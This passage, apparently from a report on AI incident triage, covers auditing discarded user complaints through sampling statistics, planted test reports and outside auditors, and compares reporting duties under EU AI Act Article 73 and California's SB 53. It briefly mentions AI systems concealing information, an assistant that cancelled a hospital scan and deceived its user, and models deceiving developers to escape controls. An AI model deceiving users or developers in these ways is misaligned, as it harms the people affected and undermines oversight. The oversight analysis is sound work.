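The simplest check on discarded reports is to have a second person read a random sample without seeing the first decision. Suppose an auditor reads 300 discards and finds no missed failures. If 1% of the pile were missed failures, this would happen only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For any large sample with no misses, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3 divided by the sample size.

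In the earlier screening example, the screener rejected 9,483 of 10,000 reports. A clean sample of 300 couldn't rule out that about 1% of the rejected reports, or about 95, were new failures. The whole collection contained only 20 new failures, so the screener could have missed all of them.

In that example, the pile contained two missed failures. A random sample of 300 reports would have only a 6% chance of including at least one of them. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read about 7,400 reports, which would take all five reviewers 37 days.

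Random samples are much better at measuring common mistakes. If 15 of the 300 had been wrongly closed as duplicates, the error rate would be about 5%, with a likely range of 3% to 8%. The pile would contain roughly 270 to 770 such reports, and the company would know that its matching rule needed improving.

To find rare failures, an auditor has to look where they are most likely to be. These places include reports that scored just below the cut-off, reports on which two screeners disagreed, and clear descriptions that fitted no category. They also include reports from people who complained again after the company closed their report, as the Claude Code tracker suggests. Suppose 500 of the 9,483 discards fall into these groups, including both missed failures. Reading all 500 takes the team two and a half days and should find both, while a random 500 would have about a 10% chance of including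 at least one.

A targeted sample provides little information about the error rate among the other discarded reports, and it finds nothing if the missed reports look completely ordinary. A company could split its audit time between a monthly random sample and the suspicious groups.

The company can measure the screener directly with planted test reports. Staff write reports of serious or unfamiliar failures, mix them in with the real ones and count how many the screener flags. Airport security does the same when it adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If the screener flags 45 of 50 planted reports, its sensitivity is about 90%, with a likely range of 78% to 97%. The company would have to read 25,000 reports in full to get 50 natural examples at a rate of 20 in 10,000.

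The result depends on how realistic the planted reports are. A tidy paragraph by a safety researcher would be easier to spot than a frightened user's email, so it is better to start from real complaints and change the details. The Gemini complaint would make a good test because the user objected to the use of stored information, but the more important failure was the concealment. Staff also have to remove the planted reports before anyone counts them or tries to reproduce them. The test covers only failures that its writers could imagine.

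All of these audits need someone who can recognise a wrongly discarded report. Two people read the Wisconsin trooper's report and set it aside, and a third with the same idea of how airbags worked might have done the same. An auditor from another team, or from outside the company, is more likely to question the first readers' assumptions.

People who send reports can also act as auditors if they know what happened to their reports. An NVD user can see the "Not Scheduled" label and write to NIST. Someone who complains to a chatbot company could similarly object if the company told them that nobody had investigated their complaint and explained how to object.

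### When the law sets the deadline

For the most serious cases, the law can override a company's own order of work. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both require companies to report certain incidents by a deadline:

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medical devices | Developers of frontier models, the largest general-purpose models |
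| What they must report | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | Deaths or injuries from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls |
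| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days |
| Shorter deadlines | 10 days for a death, 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Who receives the report | The national market surveillance authority | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases |
| What the public can do | Complain to the authority about a suspected breach of the Act | Report an incident to the same office |

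SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 73, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, to as late as December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so the delay would postpone most of its effect. Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

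Most of the complaints described so far would trigger neither Article 73 nor SB 53. The man who stopped taking his blood thinner felt faint but recovered, and a general chatbot is usually not a high-risk system. The assistant that cancelled the hospital scan deceived a user, but SB 53 covers models that deceive their developers. A company that investigated only what these laws require would ignore both complaints.

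The California and EU laws give the receiving offices only rough guidance on sorting reports, and neither sets an order for reading them or requires an audit of those set aside. California's Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. From 2027 it must publish an anonymised annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, which can leave out public reports that nobody opened. In the EU, the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of a company's notification.

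The deadlines also depend on the company's triage. The EU deadline starts when the company becomes aware of the incident, and California's starts when the developer discovers it. If a report of a death sits unread for 54 days, the company could argue that the deadline period had not started. Drug companies can less easily argue this, because their deadline starts once they have a report that meets the four minimum criteria.
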